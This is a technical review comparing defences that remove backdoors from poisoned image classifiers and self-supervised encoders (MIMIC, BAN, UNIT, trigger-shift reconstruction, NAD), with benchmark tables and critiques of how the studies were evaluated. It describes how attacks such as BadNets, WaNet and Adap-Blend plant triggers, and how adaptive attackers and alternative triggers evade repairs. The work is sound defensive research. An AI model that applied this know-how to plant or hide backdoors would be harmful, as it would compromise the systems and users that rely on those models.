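The evidence for separating the two comes from measurements on a poisoned encoder. Mutual information rose with depth on clean images but stayed close to zero on triggered ones. Han, Sun and colleagues conclude that the last layers contain mainly useful knowledge, but the near-zero values could also arise if the trigger gives every image nearly the same final features. There would then be almost no uncertainty about those features to reduce, so mutual information would be close to zero at every layer, including the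 layers that carry the backdoor.

### How well MIMIC works

Han, Sun and colleagues tested MIMIC on BadEncoder, an attack in which the attacker controls the encoder's training, and BASSL, in which the attacker only poisons the training data. The researchers trained encoders on CIFAR-10 or STL-10 (another set of small photographs), repaired them with 2,000 clean images, and trained classifiers on each encoder for three other tasks. The table shows averages, in per cent, over the six combinations of training set and task.

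| Attack | Measure | No defence | Fine-tuning | NAD | MEDIC | MIMIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadEncoder | ASR | 97.67 | 17.54 | 18.69 | 13.95 | 8.14 |
| BadEncoder | Clean accuracy | 76.30 | 68.17 | 71.48 | 65.79 | 76.77 |
| BASSL | ASR | 50.68 | 16.94 | 17.31 | 10.57 | 9.84 |
| BASSL | Clean accuracy | 72.92 | 70.37 | 70.78 | 66.28 | 74.46 |

MIMIC's clearest advantage over MEDIC is its accuracy, which is 8 to 11 points higher. On BASSL, their ASRs differ by less than one point. The comparison may put MEDIC at a disadvantage, because its impact score needs a classification loss, which any version for unlabelled data has to replace.

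Average accuracy on BadEncoder was unchanged because a gain of about seven points on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, offset losses of two to four points on the other tasks. The student may have learned features that suit house numbers better than the original encoder's did.

Some of the remaining ASR may not come from a backdoor. It was 12% to 18% on SVHN, and Han, Sun and colleagues report that a classifier with a clean encoder assigns a similar share of triggered images to the target class. The trigger is a white square of 10 × 10 pixels, which covers about a tenth of a CIFAR-10 image and can easily hide what the image shows.

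An ablation shows that starting from scratch is not enough here either. With only L_0 and L_1, the student's ASR was 69.04% when the encoder was trained on CIFAR-10 and the classifier sorted traffic signs. The full method reduced it to 1.36% for the same pair. The 69.04% reflects the loss of both the layer weights and the attention maps, but removing only the weights also raised the ASR, so the guidance from mutual information seems to help.

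Surprisingly, copying more of the poisoned teacher by adding the attention maps removes more of the backdoor. Han, Sun and colleagues found that λ₂ had to be above 1,000 for a low ASR, so one possible reason is that matching the attention maps dominates training and the student matches the teacher's final features less closely. As in NAD, matching attention maps also lets the student arrange its channels differently. Giving all layers the same weight and varying λ₂ would help separate these effects from the benefit of mutual information.

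MIMIC still reduced the ASR when a quarter of the defender's supposedly clean images were poisoned. This may be easier for MIMIC than for defences that use labels, because its losses don't use the attacker's labels for the triggered images.

The adaptive attacker added a loss that made clean and triggered images look alike in terms of mutual information. This was a mild test, because the added loss weakened the attack to an ASR of only 33.29% before any defence. MIMIC reduced the ASR to 11.88%.

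The method reduces accuracy more on ordinary classifiers. Against BadNets with three triggers on CIFAR-10, it cut the ASR from 100% to between 0.01% and 5.77%, but accuracy fell by about six points each time. In the MEDIC paper's tests, MEDIC lowered accuracy by 4.7 points against BadNets.

A defender may not know whether an encoder is poisoned, so MIMIC's effect on clean encoders also matters. Han, Sun and colleagues report only small losses, but the accuracies they give for clean encoders after repair (72.22%, 81.33% and 75.32%) are identical to those for encoders poisoned by BadEncoder. The match on all three tasks suggests a copying error, so the effect on clean encoders remains uncertain.

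*Poison-then-Hide* (Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues, 2026) independently tested a variant of MIMIC that learns from a clean or pruned reference encoder. The average attack success rate fell below 4%, but rose back to between 7% and 47% after ordinary fine-tuning.

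## Other ways to locate the poisoned features

MEDIC computes its importance weights from clean images, on which a backdoor is mostly inactive. Three other repair methods are designed to get better evidence of which features are poisoned. BAN disturbs the network's weights until the backdoor becomes active, UNIT measures how strongly each neuron normally responds, and a method from November 2025 calculates how a trigger would have to shift the network's last features. None of them uses distillation, but a distillation mask needs the same kind of evidence. Each relies on a different assumption about what separates poisoned features from ordinary ones.

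### BAN: disturbing the weights

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *BAN*, assume that small changes to the weights can activate a backdoor without its trigger. They multiply each neuron's weights by 1 + δ and its bias by 1 + ξ, and search for the values of δ and ξ, within a limit (0.3 on CIFAR-10), that most increase the classification error on clean images. A clean network's errors are then spread over the classes, whereas a backdoored network assigns many of the misclassified images to the target class, because the changes activate neurons that lead to that class.

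The outcome varied a lot from one search to the next, so they added a mask u on the last feature map before the classifier, with a value between 0 and 1 for each activation. They train the mask on clean images to minimise

L(B(F ⊙ u), y) − L(B(F ⊙ (1 − u)), y) + λ|u|

As before, F is the feature map, B is the final classifier and L is the cross-entropy. The symbol ⊙ denotes entry-by-entry multiplication of two arrays. The first term is low when the features that the mask keeps classify the images correctly. The second term lowers the total when the features it removes classify the images badly, as backdoor features should. The last term is the sparsity term, where |u| is the sum of the mask's entries.

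Without the sparsity term, a mask of all ones is almost ideal, because it keeps every feature and the classifier can only guess from what is left. On a BadNets network, the mask's entries summed to 8,054 out of a possible 8,192 without the term and 2,259 with it. BTI-DBF, an earlier detector, uses the same objective without the term. It recognised 5 of 20 BadNets networks and none of 20 with a blended trigger. Adding the term raised these counts to 18 and 20.

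A defender can choose λ without the trigger by watching the size of the mask. In Xu and colleagues' example, the mask's entries sum to 7,898 at λ = 0.7, 597 at 0.8 and 22 at 0.9, and they use 0.75. A small error in λ can therefore change the mask greatly. The code must also rescale |u|, because a penalty of 0.75 on each of 8,192 entries would far outweigh the two cross-entropies.

The detection method passes clean images through the disturbed network, keeps only the features selected by 1 − u, and checks whether the predictions concentrate in one class. With 1% of the training data, it flagged 290 of 300 backdoored CIFAR-10 networks and none of 60 clean ones.

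The mask separates features less well than you would expect from these numbers. On the BadNets network, the features it kept gave a cross-entropy of 0.21 and the rest gave 0.26, so both parts classified clean images well. Results for the blended trigger were similar. Xu and colleagues conclude that these backdoors are less prominent in the features than those of newer attacks such as WaNet, where the rest gave 2.34. But random guessing gives 2.30, and the WaNet mask had kept 90% of the features, so the remaining tenth may simply contain very little information. Of the five attacks in this test, only Bpp, which reduces the number of colours in an image, gave a cross-entropy clearly above guessing for the features outside the mask (2.80).

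How well the mask separates poisoned features from ordinary ones also depends on how much of the data the attacker poisons. With BadNets, the cross-entropy of the features outside the mask was 4.27 when 50% of the data was poisoned but 0.17 when 1% was, although the ASR at 1% was still 98.7%. An attacker can therefore plant a nearly perfect backdoor whose features the mask hardly separates from ordinary ones. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed mask does not always match the division between the two kinds of feature.

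The repair doesn't use the mask at all. It fine-tunes the network on 5% of the training data to classify clean images correctly both with and without the disturbance:

L(f(x; w, b), y) + 0.5 L(f(x; (1 + δ)w, (1 + ξ)b), y)

Here f(x; w, b) is the network's output for image x with weights w and biases b. On five CIFAR-10 attacks, the method reduced the average ASR from 99.3% to 2.2% and accuracy from 93.8% to 92.4%. Plain fine-tuning left an ASR of 38.8% and did nothing against the blended trigger.

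A neuron that serves both the backdoor and the ordinary task can survive this repair, because training corrects the neuron's effect instead of deleting the neuron. Adversarial neuron pruning (ANP) uses a similar disturbance to choose neurons for removal. When Xu and colleagues compared ANP with BAN on the same networks, the ASR for the blended trigger was 97.2% after ANP and 1.0% after BAN. ANP did better on one of the five attacks and kept slightly more accuracy on all of them. BAN did less well on Swin, a vision Transformer, where the blended trigger still had an ASR of 26.2% and accuracy fell by six points. All the ASR figures are for the planted trigger.

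### UNIT: a bound for every neuron

*UNIT* relies on a simpler assumption, that a trigger drives the neurons it uses well above the values they reach on clean images. The method gives each neuron an upper bound σ and clips any activation F that exceeds it:

F̂ = min(F, σ)

Suppose a channel has an activation of 0.5 on a clean image and 3.0 once the attacker adds a yellow square. A bound of 1.2 leaves the first value unchanged and cuts the second to 1.2, so the gap shrinks from 2.5 to 0.7. A single additive mask, as in RobustKD, would leave the gap at 2.5.

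The defender sets the bounds as follows:

1. Split the clean subset, using four-fifths to train the bounds and one-fifth to check accuracy.
2. Start each bound at the neuron's average activation plus four standard deviations.
3. Adjust the bounds to lower L_CE + α Σ|σ|, which balances the cross-entropy against the total size of the bounds. The network's weights do not change.
4. After each step, halve α if accuracy has fallen by more than the allowed amount, and double it otherwise.
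5. After about 50 steps, keep the tightest bounds that stayed within the allowed loss.

The main choice left to the defender is how much accuracy loss to allow, and they can make it without knowing the trigger. *UNIT* reports how this choice affects a CIFAR-10 network with a Trojan backdoor. Before the defence, the network had an accuracy of 94.73% and an ASR of 100%.

| Allowed loss | Clean accuracy | ASR |
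|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 94.08 | 4.01 |
| 0.1 | 93.89 | 3.56 |
| 2 | 92.38 | 2.17 |
| 5 | 88.36 | 1.40 |
| 10 | 84.21 | 1.12 |

Most of the backdoor disappears with less than one point of accuracy lost. Raising the limit above the default of 2% loses much more accuracy but barely lowers the ASR, since a clean network with 92% accuracy would have an ASR of about 1% anyway. The first two rows give an idea of the noise, because their ASRs differ by half a point even though their limits are equivalent. With 500 images for checking accuracy, one image is worth 0.2 points, so limits of 0.01% and 0.1% both allow no drop in accuracy.

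In a test on the DFST attack, which gives the whole image a sunny look, clipping worked better when each neuron's bound was trained individually. Clipping every neuron at 3.5 standard deviations above its average left accuracy at about 90% and the ASR at about 20%. Clipping at 1.5 standard deviations cut the ASR to 4% but also cut accuracy to 40%. Trained bounds gave an accuracy of 91.6% and an ASR of 4.0%.

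*UNIT* calls neurons that serve both tasks hybrid neurons, and clipping suits them because it preserves their ordinary responses. When the researchers set excessive activations to zero instead, the average ASR over six attacks was 15.2%, compared with 5.6% for clipping on the same six. Clipping also gave slightly higher accuracy. *UNIT* itself compares the 15.2% with 3.2% for clipping, but the 3.2% is an average over 14 attacks.

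Across 14 attacks on CIFAR-10, with 5% of the training data, *UNIT* reports an average ASR of 3.2% and an accuracy of 91.8%. Neural Attention Distillation left an ASR of 12.9% and an accuracy of 90.9%. The best of the other defences, which retrains the network first on random labels and then on correct ones, left an ASR of 8.1%. UNIT's advantage comes mainly from a few hard attacks. On the reflection attack, it left 6.6%, compared with 53.0% for Neural Attention Distillation. On WaNet it did slightly worse, with 2.4% compared with 1.9%.

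The method fails when triggered activations stay within the normal range. Two clean-label attacks, Narcissus and COMBAT, probably work this way. The ASR of Narcissus fell only from 95.5% to 38.0%, and that of COMBAT from 88.7% to 48.6%. Five other recent defences did no better on Narcissus, and none did better on COMBAT. Adap-Blend, which trains the network on weakened versions of the trigger to bring clean and triggered features closer together, still had an ASR of 15.0% after the defence. This rose to 47.6% when the clean subset shrank from 5% to 1% of the training data, although the average over all attacks rose only to 5.9%.

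UNIT did better against an adaptive attack. The attacker trained a BadNets network with a penalty on the difference between clean and triggered activations, which cut the measured difference from 0.11 to 0.0015, but UNIT still reduced the ASR to about 1%. However, the penalty applies to the average squared difference, which can become very small while a few neurons still respond strongly. BadNets is also an easy backdoor to remove, so applying the same penalty to Adap-Blend would be a harder test.

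UNIT never changes the weights, so the backdoor remains in the network and the bounds have to stay in place. They add only about 2.5% to the running time. They would be less useful for protecting a student during compression, because most activations on clean images should lie below the bounds, so clipping would change little of what the student copies.

### Reconstructing the shift that a trigger causes

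In *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation*, Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues (2025) try to calculate the unknown trigger's effect directly. A trigger-activated change is the difference between a neuron's activation on an image with the trigger and on the same image without it. They estimate these changes in the latent representation, the list of numbers that the final classifier receives, reasoning that the effects of earlier layers accumulate there.

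Their main assumption is that the trigger shifts all images in roughly the same way, and by little more than it takes to reach the target class. For each class k, they therefore look for the smallest shift s that would move every clean image into that class:

minimise ½‖s‖², subject to (w_k − w_j) · (x̂_i + s) ≥ 0 for every image i and every other class j

Here x̂_i is the latent representation of image i, and w_k is the vector of classifier weights for class k. The condition means that class k must score at least as high as every other class. (The published condition leaves out the classifier's biases.) For each rival class, only the image that is hardest to move matters, so the conditions reduce to one per rival:

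(w_k − w_j) · s ≥ r_j, where r_j is the largest value of (w_j − w_k) · x̂_i over the images

With 2,500 images and ten classes, this leaves 9 conditions instead of 22,500. Standard duality theory then gives the solution as a weighted sum of the differences between classifier weights:

s = Σ_j c_j (w_k − w_j), with every c_j ≥ 0

The weights c_j maximise Σ_j c_j r_j − ½‖s‖². A solution certainly exists if the differences are linearly independent, which requires fewer rival classes than entries in the latent representation.

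For example, with two classes and w_k − w_j = (3, 4), suppose class k trails by 10 on the hardest image. The smallest shift that closes this gap is (1.2, 1.6), with length 2. If planting a backdoor has moved the boundary so that class k trails by only 5, the shift has length 1. The target class should therefore have an unusually short shift. A weakness of this method is that one odd image can determine the whole answer.

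To find the target class, Iwahana and colleagues score each class by subtracting the average length from the class's length and dividing by the standard deviation. They treat a class as poisoned if its score is below −2.0 on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, or below −3.5 on TinyImageNet (200 classes of small images). In the main test, this method found the right class in all 18 backdoored networks and flagged no class in three clean networks.

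They acknowledge that this works only when one class is poisoned. With ten classes, if two had equally short shifts and the rest were equal, both would score exactly −2.0 and go undetected. A possible fallback is to skip the search and train against the shift of a randomly chosen class at each step. With this method, the average ASR was 4% to 5% on all three data sets, but the worst case was 20.2%, and accuracy on TinyImageNet fell by five points.

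The repair fine-tunes the network so that clean images keep their correct labels even after the shift s_p of the poisoned class p:

L(f(x), y) + β L(B(x̂ + s_p), y)

The algorithm calculates s_p once, before fine-tuning, so the network could in principle reduce the loss by enlarging all its features. This would make a fixed shift less important without making the network less sensitive to the real trigger. The low ASRs suggest that this is not the main effect.

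The table compares the method with four others when the clean subset is 5% of the training data. FT-SAM fine-tunes towards weights that can change slightly without raising the loss, and SAU is Wei and colleagues' shared adversarial unlearning. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then ASR, as percentages averaged over six attacks.

| Data set and network | No defence | Fine-pruning | ANP | FT-SAM | SAU | Reconstructed shift |
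|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 93.73 / 99.71 | 93.48 / 19.57 | 89.88 / 49.34 | 92.86 / 2.02 | 89.96 / 1.14 | 92.24 / 2.43 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 92.20 / 99.54 | 91.39 / 13.63 | 33.81 / 24.96 | 90.25 / 6.46 | 88.15 / 2.59 | 89.40 / 1.73 |
| GTSRB, ResNet-18 | 94.23 / 98.95 | 94.83 / 65.36 | 84.20 / 59.39 | 94.57 / 34.09 | 92.85 / 0.09 | 93.94 / 2.39 |

Iwahana and colleagues overstate their results by calling them consistently superior. FT-SAM did slightly better on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, and SAU removed more of the backdoors in two of the three rows but lost some accuracy. The new method is the most consistent of the group. It also did well on TinyImageNet, with an average ASR of 0.4% and an accuracy of 58.9%, down from 62.2%. The ANP network's 34% accuracy suggests that not every baseline had suitable settings.

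The method's settings may be hard for a defender to choose. Iwahana and colleagues used a β of 0.5 on CIFAR-10, 2.0 on GTSRB and 0.1 on TinyImageNet, choosing these values based on the ASR as well as accuracy. Having little clean data can also reduce accuracy. With 1% of the training data, accuracy on GTSRB fell from 94.2% to 70.2%, though on CIFAR-10 it was still 90.6%.

Neurons shared between tasks are less of a problem for this method, because it trains against a direction in the latent representation and doesn't have to assign each neuron to one task. Iwahana and colleagues also tried pruning the neurons with the largest reconstructed changes. On CIFAR-10 this left an average ASR of 46.0%, and fine-tuning the pruned network raised the BadNets ASR back to 100%. On TinyImageNet, though, pruning followed by fine-tuning worked as well as the main method. So even with a good estimate of which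 neurons respond to the trigger, pruning them may not remove the backdoor.

The assumption of a small shift is more doubtful. Iwahana and colleagues argue that an inconspicuous trigger must cause a small change in the latent representation. But a network can amplify a faint pattern, and *UNIT* found that triggers raise some activations far above normal. Iwahana and colleagues' better evidence is a CIFAR-10 plot in which the calculated shift correlates strongly with the real one. If a trigger shifts the representation in the same direction but further, it might still work on a network trained to resist s_p.

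### The same attacks, three repairs

All three methods have results on CIFAR-10 for BadNets, a blended trigger and WaNet, with a ResNet-18 and 5% of the training data. Each cell again gives clean accuracy, then ASR.

| Attack | BAN | UNIT | Reconstructed shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 92.06 / 1.97 | 92.48 / 0.78 | 92.03 / 10.88 |
| Blend | 92.72 / 4.10 | 91.99 / 1.18 | 91.84 / 1.69 |
| WaNet | 92.05 / 0.91 | 91.02 / 2.44 | 92.39 / 0.52 |

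The networks and some of the triggers differ, so gaps of one or two percentage points mean little. The 10.88% is harder to dismiss, because FT-SAM left only 2.78% on the same network. The 10.88% also rose to 14.18% when the defender had twice as much clean data.

Attacks designed to blur the difference between clean and triggered features test more directly whether the two can be separated. After BAN was applied to one such attack, the attack success rate was 10.2% and accuracy had fallen by nearly four points. UNIT left Adap-Blend with a success rate of 15.0%. Iwahana and colleagues did not test this kind of attack.

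## Independent tests of whether the backdoor is gone

Almost every ASR so far measures the response to the attacker's original trigger. A low ASR shows that a defence disabled this trigger, but not that it erased the underlying representation, meaning the features the network learned from the poisoned data and their link to the target class.

In a traffic-sign network, a backdoor might use a channel that responds to yellow squares and raises the score for speed-limit signs. A repair could stop the channel from responding to the planted yellow square, but an orange square might still work. Or it could leave the response intact and cut its link to the classifier's score, which later training might restore. Either repair would bring the planted trigger's ASR near zero, as would a repair that removed both the response and the link.

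The repair by Iwahana and colleagues trains the network to tolerate the shift that the trigger causes in its last features, so the shift may remain after the repair. This may not matter as long as the shift still doesn't change the classifier's output.

Some repairs have disabled a backdoor without removing it. Fine-tuning fully revived the BadNets backdoor after pruning in a test by Iwahana and colleagues, and partly revived backdoors in the *Poison-then-Hide* tests of a MIMIC variant. Ordinary fine-tuning images contain no trigger, so they cannot have taught the network the backdoor again. *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack* (2024) also reports dormant backdoors in defended models, using a measure called the backdoor existence coefficient.

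### Alternative triggers after NAD and BAN

An alternative trigger is a pattern other than the planted one that activates the same backdoor. Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026), in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, tested whether alternative triggers still work after a repair. They planted four backdoors in ResNet-18 networks for CIFAR-10 and repaired them with NAD or BAN. One of these, Input-Aware, generates a different trigger for each image. The table gives the ASR in per cent after each repair.

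| Attack | NAD, planted trigger | NAD, alternative triggers | BAN, planted trigger | BAN, alternative triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 8.92 | 63.38 | 11.73 | 80.88 |
| Blend | 7.86 | 79.11 | 9.44 | 87.48 |
| WaNet | 10.37 | 68.06 | 8.58 | 81.96 |
| Input-Aware | 10.43 | 85.02 | 21.13 | 74.22 |

Clean networks in the same study assigned about 10% of triggered images to the target class, probably because the test included images that already belonged to it. An ASR of about 10% therefore means the planted trigger no longer works. By this measure, NAD disabled all four planted triggers, and BAN disabled all but the Input-Aware trigger.

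Each alternative trigger is a small change calculated for one image and one network, so the attacker needs detailed knowledge of the repaired network. An ordinary trigger, such as a sticker, works on any stop sign, and the person who puts it there needs no access to the network. Abad and colleagues say the strongest evidence for their view would be a single pattern that works across many images and networks, but they have not yet tested whether this is possible.

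The repairs also differ from the published versions. NAD normally uses a fine-tuned copy of the poisoned network as its teacher, but here the teacher was trained on unpoisoned data and had no backdoor to pass on. BAN used a disturbance of 0.1 instead of the 0.3 its designers used on CIFAR-10. The results do not include clean accuracy after either repair, so it is unclear how much the repairs damaged the network.

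### The geometric argument

Abad and colleagues explain the results by how a trigger moves an image's features.

1. A trigger shifts the features of different images in roughly the same direction. The researchers estimate this backdoor direction by comparing the average features of images with and without the trigger.
2. The classifier's weights for the target class point partly in that direction, so the shift raises the target's score. In a test on 100 images, the target class had an average probability of about 7% before the shift, 90% after six-tenths of it and nearly 100% after all of it.
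3. A CIFAR-10 image contains 3,072 numbers, and the network reduces them to 512 features. Many different changes to the image can therefore produce much the same shift.
4. A repair may stop the planted trigger from causing the shift without changing how the classifier responds to it. Another pattern that causes the shift would still work.

This argument depends on assumptions about typical networks, although the abstract calls it a theoretical proof. Its last step is also an inference from the success of the alternative triggers. A more direct test would measure how closely the target's weights still align with the original backdoor direction after NAD or BAN.

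Clean networks also have directions that lead to each class, such as the direction from the average features of all other images to the average features of stop signs. Many small changes to an image can move its features in such a direction, so the existence of these changes is not enough to show that a network has a backdoor.

### The missing comparison with clean networks

Abad and colleagues tested clean networks only with the planted triggers. They did not search for alternative triggers for these networks, either before or after NAD or BAN. This is a serious gap because small, calculated changes to an image can make most ordinary image classifiers predict a chosen class. The 63% to 87% in the table could come from a surviving backdoor, this general weakness, or both.

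The researchers acknowledge that a calculated change may reach the target class by a route unrelated to the backdoor. They say that theirs must use the backdoor because they shift the features in the backdoor direction, but that direction may overlap with the ordinary route to the target class. In the geometric argument, they also define the "backdoor region" as all features that the classifier assigns to the target class, including those of ordinary images of that class. By this definition, any error in favour of the target counts as using the backdoor.

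The results before any repair give some reason to doubt that alternative triggers depend on the backdoor. WaNet had the weakest planted trigger in all six combinations of data set and network, with an ASR of only 60% on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18. Yet alternative triggers worked best on the WaNet networks in all four combinations that used CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. If they depended on the backdoor, they would probably work less well where it is weak. However, WaNet's backdoor could be strong and its faint warp an unreliable way to activate it.

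The repair tests are harder to interpret because the size of the pixel changes they used is unknown. The main tests of alternative triggers limited changes to between 8 and 32 brightness levels out of 255 per pixel, and some further tests used limits of 2 or 4. If the repair tests used a limit of 32, both repairs would have made alternative triggers less effective, since these worked on 92% to 100% of images before any repair. With a limit of 8, a standard search for changes that lead to the target class succeeded on only 22% of images in the unrepaired Input-Aware network. If the repair tests used that limit, the 85% after NAD would suggest that the repair had made the network easier to fool, which is different from leaving a backdoor in place.

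Abad and colleagues also fine-tuned networks on alternative triggers with the correct labels, then calculated new triggers. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, the new triggers still worked on 95% to 99% of images for BadNets, Blend and WaNet, even with a limit of 8. They conclude that the backdoor region is too large to remove one trigger at a time. But five rounds of such training probably wouldn't fix a clean network's general weakness either.

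Mu and colleagues had found that over 40% of adversarial examples ended up in the target class of a WaNet backdoor, but Abad and colleagues found that only 1.03% did. They conclude that the backdoor lies far from most images, and that a defender cannot rule out a backdoor just because ordinary adversarial examples don't end up in its target class. A repair such as NBA, which uses adversarial examples as simulated triggers, might therefore miss the backdoor in these networks.

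The study shows that a planted trigger can stop working while small calculated changes to an input still make the network predict the target class. It does not show how much of this remaining vulnerability is due to the backdoor.

### Moved and strengthened triggers

Simple variations on the planted trigger avoid part of this problem because they work without any calculation for each image, and a clean network should rarely respond to them.

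In BackdoorBench, Wu and colleagues planted backdoors with one version of a trigger and tested them with others. On CIFAR-10, a patch in the top-right corner could activate a backdoor planted with a patch in the top-left corner, but a patch in either bottom corner could not. This pattern did not hold on CIFAR-100. Triggers generally became more interchangeable as the poisoned share of the data grew.

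*Supplementary Material of "BackdoorBench"* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2022) reports that a backdoor planted with an image blended in at 10% strength also responded to the same image at 20% or 30%, but a backdoor planted at 30% did not respond easily to weaker versions. Another attack hides a string of text in each image, and many other strings of the same length were likely to activate its backdoor.

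These tests used networks without a defence. Repeating them after NAD or BAN would be an easy way to check whether a repair has disabled only the exact trigger. If a moved patch had an ASR of 60% in the repaired network and 2% in a clean one, part of the backdoor would almost certainly have survived.

### Never-poisoned twins

The October 2026 *TARE* study has the kind of control that the alternative-trigger study lacks, an almost unpoisoned twin for each poisoned network, although Xu and colleagues use it to measure accuracy. Applying the same defence to both networks gives two losses:

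reported cost = accuracy of the poisoned network − its accuracy after the defence

tare = accuracy of the twin − its accuracy after the defence

The tare here is how much the defence harms a network that has no backdoor. The term comes from weighing, where the tare is the weight of the empty container, which is subtracted to find the weight of the contents.

On BadNets, shared adversarial unlearning, the method of Wei and colleagues, lowered the healthy network's accuracy by 2.70 points (the tare) and the poisoned network's by 1.39 (the reported loss). Because the healthy network lost more accuracy, the reported loss cannot be the result of removing the backdoor.

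Subtracting the accuracy that a clean twin loses under the same defence does not isolate the loss from removing the backdoor either, because the poisoned networks started out less accurate than their twins, and a defence may repair part of that gap for reasons unrelated to the backdoor. To examine this, Xu and colleagues made clean networks slightly worse by mislabelling 3% of the training images or leaving out a quarter of them. Both kinds started a little over one point below their twins. Under the same defences, the mislabelled networks lost 0.65 points less accuracy than their twins, and the networks trained on less data lost 0.25 points more, though the second difference could be chance. Neither kind had a backdoor, so the reason a network starts out less accurate can affect how much accuracy backdoor removal appears to take away.

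A twin also has to be nearly free of the backdoor. BackdoorBench does not accept a poisoned share of zero, so most of the twins were trained with ten poisoned images out of 50,000. For the blended trigger, even ten images gave the twins an ASR of 11% to 16%, compared with 2% to 3% for networks trained without the trigger. Xu and colleagues therefore used only one poisoned image for those twins.

Training does not always implant a strong backdoor. In three of eleven WaNet networks, the ASR before any defence was only 37% to 75%, although clean accuracy was normal. At this rate, a study that trains only one WaNet network has a better than one in four chance of testing a defence on a weak attack. The WaNet network in the alternative-trigger study, with an ASR of 60%, looks like such a case.

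BackdoorBench's version of adversarial neuron pruning chooses how much to prune by looking at the attack success rate on the test set, which a defender cannot do. In the tests with the twins, the method's tare on BadNets rose from 2.49 to 6.44 points when it used a rule that a defender could follow.

Xu and colleagues state that their cost figures do not show whether a defence has removed a backdoor, but the same design could test this for alternative triggers. Suppose these triggers work on 80% of images in a repaired BadNets network. If they also work on 75% in its repaired twin, nearly all of their success comes from ordinary weakness, whereas if they work on only 20% in the twin, most of it comes from the poison.

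### Why NAD left 48% in one setup and 1.4% in another

Even tests with the planted trigger can give very different results for nominally the same attack and defence. After repair with NAD, BadNets had an average ASR of 1.4% in the BackdoorBench framework but 48% in networks that Xu and colleagues trained with their own code. Both tests used a learning rate of 0.01, 100 rounds of repair and a clean subset of 5%.

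The attacks trained the poisoned network differently, for 100 rounds at a learning rate of 0.01 in BackdoorBench and for 40 rounds at 0.1 in the other setup. The researchers then varied these settings in their own code. The table shows the average ASR after each repair, in per cent.

| Training of the poisoned network | Code | Networks | Fine-tuning | NAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 rounds at 0.1 | own | 8 | 37 | 48 |
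| 40 rounds at 0.01 | own | 3 | 13.2 | 44.3 |
| 100 rounds at 0.01 | own | 3 | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| 100 rounds at 0.01 | BackdoorBench | 11 | 1.5 | 1.4 |

The code for NAD probably didn't cause its poor results, because the researchers' own version did almost as well as BackdoorBench's once the poisoned network had been trained in the same way. Changing the attacker's learning rate alone made little difference to NAD, but training for longer as well made a large one. No test used 100 rounds at a learning rate of 0.1, so the longer training may help only in combination with the lower rate.

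The longer recipe also produced a slightly weaker backdoor, with an ASR of 90% before the repair instead of 94% to 95%. With only three networks, Xu and colleagues could not separate the effect of the weaker backdoor from the effect of training time, and they do not name a cause.

The defender's settings can also close the gap. The researchers first fine-tuned NAD's teacher at a learning rate of 0.01. After they corrected the teacher, NAD left an average of only 2.2% on 14 networks from their own setup. Plain fine-tuning was just as sensitive on those networks, leaving 85.6% at a learning rate of 0.01, 61.3% at 0.02 and 1.8% at 0.05. The highest rate lowers a clean network's accuracy by about four points, so a defender trying to preserve accuracy could easily choose a rate that leaves the backdoor in place.

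### NAD in BackdoorBench

BackdoorBench offers the broadest comparison of NAD with other defences, covering 8,000 pairs of attack and defence in its 2022 version and 11,492 in its 2024 version. It does not tune each defence for each attack. The 2022 version fixed NAD's attention weights at 500, 1,000 and 1,000 for its three layers. Fixed weights are closer to how a defender would use NAD than weights found by a search guided by the ASR, though better settings may exist for many of the networks.

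A larger poisoned share can make a backdoor easier to remove. On CIFAR-10, Wu and colleagues found that NAD and other methods based on fine-tuning often leave the highest ASR at medium shares. They suggest that fine-tuning changes a network more when the network fits clean images less well, and that this disrupts the backdoor. In their example, the poisoned network classified 99% of the clean subset correctly at a share of 5% but only 92% at 10%, so fine-tuning had more errors to correct at 10%.

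Fit to clean images may matter, but the *TARE* results show that it cannot be the only factor. When Xu and colleagues stopped BackdoorBench from lowering the learning rate during training, the clean twins for BadNets became less accurate, which suggests a worse fit, yet the backdoors in the poisoned networks became harder to remove.

The pattern also depends on the architecture. In the 2022 tests of NAD against BadNets, the remaining ASR kept rising with the share of poisoned data in DenseNet-161, but in VGG-19 and MobileNetV3-Large it rose and then fell. A result for one architecture at a single share is therefore weak evidence about other networks.

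Whether a backdoor can be removed depends most on the attack. In the 2024 comparison, most defences easily removed BadNets, but the blended trigger resisted all of them on all four data sets. *TARE* adds newer results from repeated runs on CIFAR-10 with 10% of the data poisoned. The table combines the results for fine-tuning, fine-pruning and NAD, and counts a backdoor as removed if its ASR is 5% or less.

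| Attack | Poisoned networks | Backdoors removed |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 11 | 33 of 33 |
| WaNet, BackdoorBench's training schedule | 8 | 21 of 24 |
| WaNet, corrected schedule | 11 | 33 of 33 |
| Blend and three others | 23 | 1 of 69 |

The other three are the reflection attack, one with a smooth low-frequency pattern, and one that hides its trigger in the image's frequencies. Across these four attacks, NAD succeeded at most once in 23 attempts. In the original NAD experiments, Li and colleagues cut the ASR of both a blended trigger and the reflection attack to about 4% or less. They used smaller, less accurate networks and set the attention weight separately for each attack.

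NAD also disabled the blended trigger in the alternative-trigger study. The teacher trained on unpoisoned data may have helped. The backdoor may also have been easier to remove because the poisoned networks in that study started from weights trained on ImageNet and learned the backdoor in at most 20 rounds.

None of these studies tests RobustKD, MEDIC or ARGD. Wu and colleagues describe ARGD but do not evaluate it, and their list of 27 defences includes neither RobustKD nor MEDIC. ARGD and MEDIC appear in later comparisons, such as those for NBA and MIMIC, but the researchers were proposing rival methods and measured success with planted triggers.

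For RobustKD, the equivalent of a twin is a student distilled in the same way from a teacher that was never poisoned. Comparing the CKD trigger's ASR in that student with its ASR in the RobustKD student would show how much of the remaining ASR comes from a surviving backdoor.
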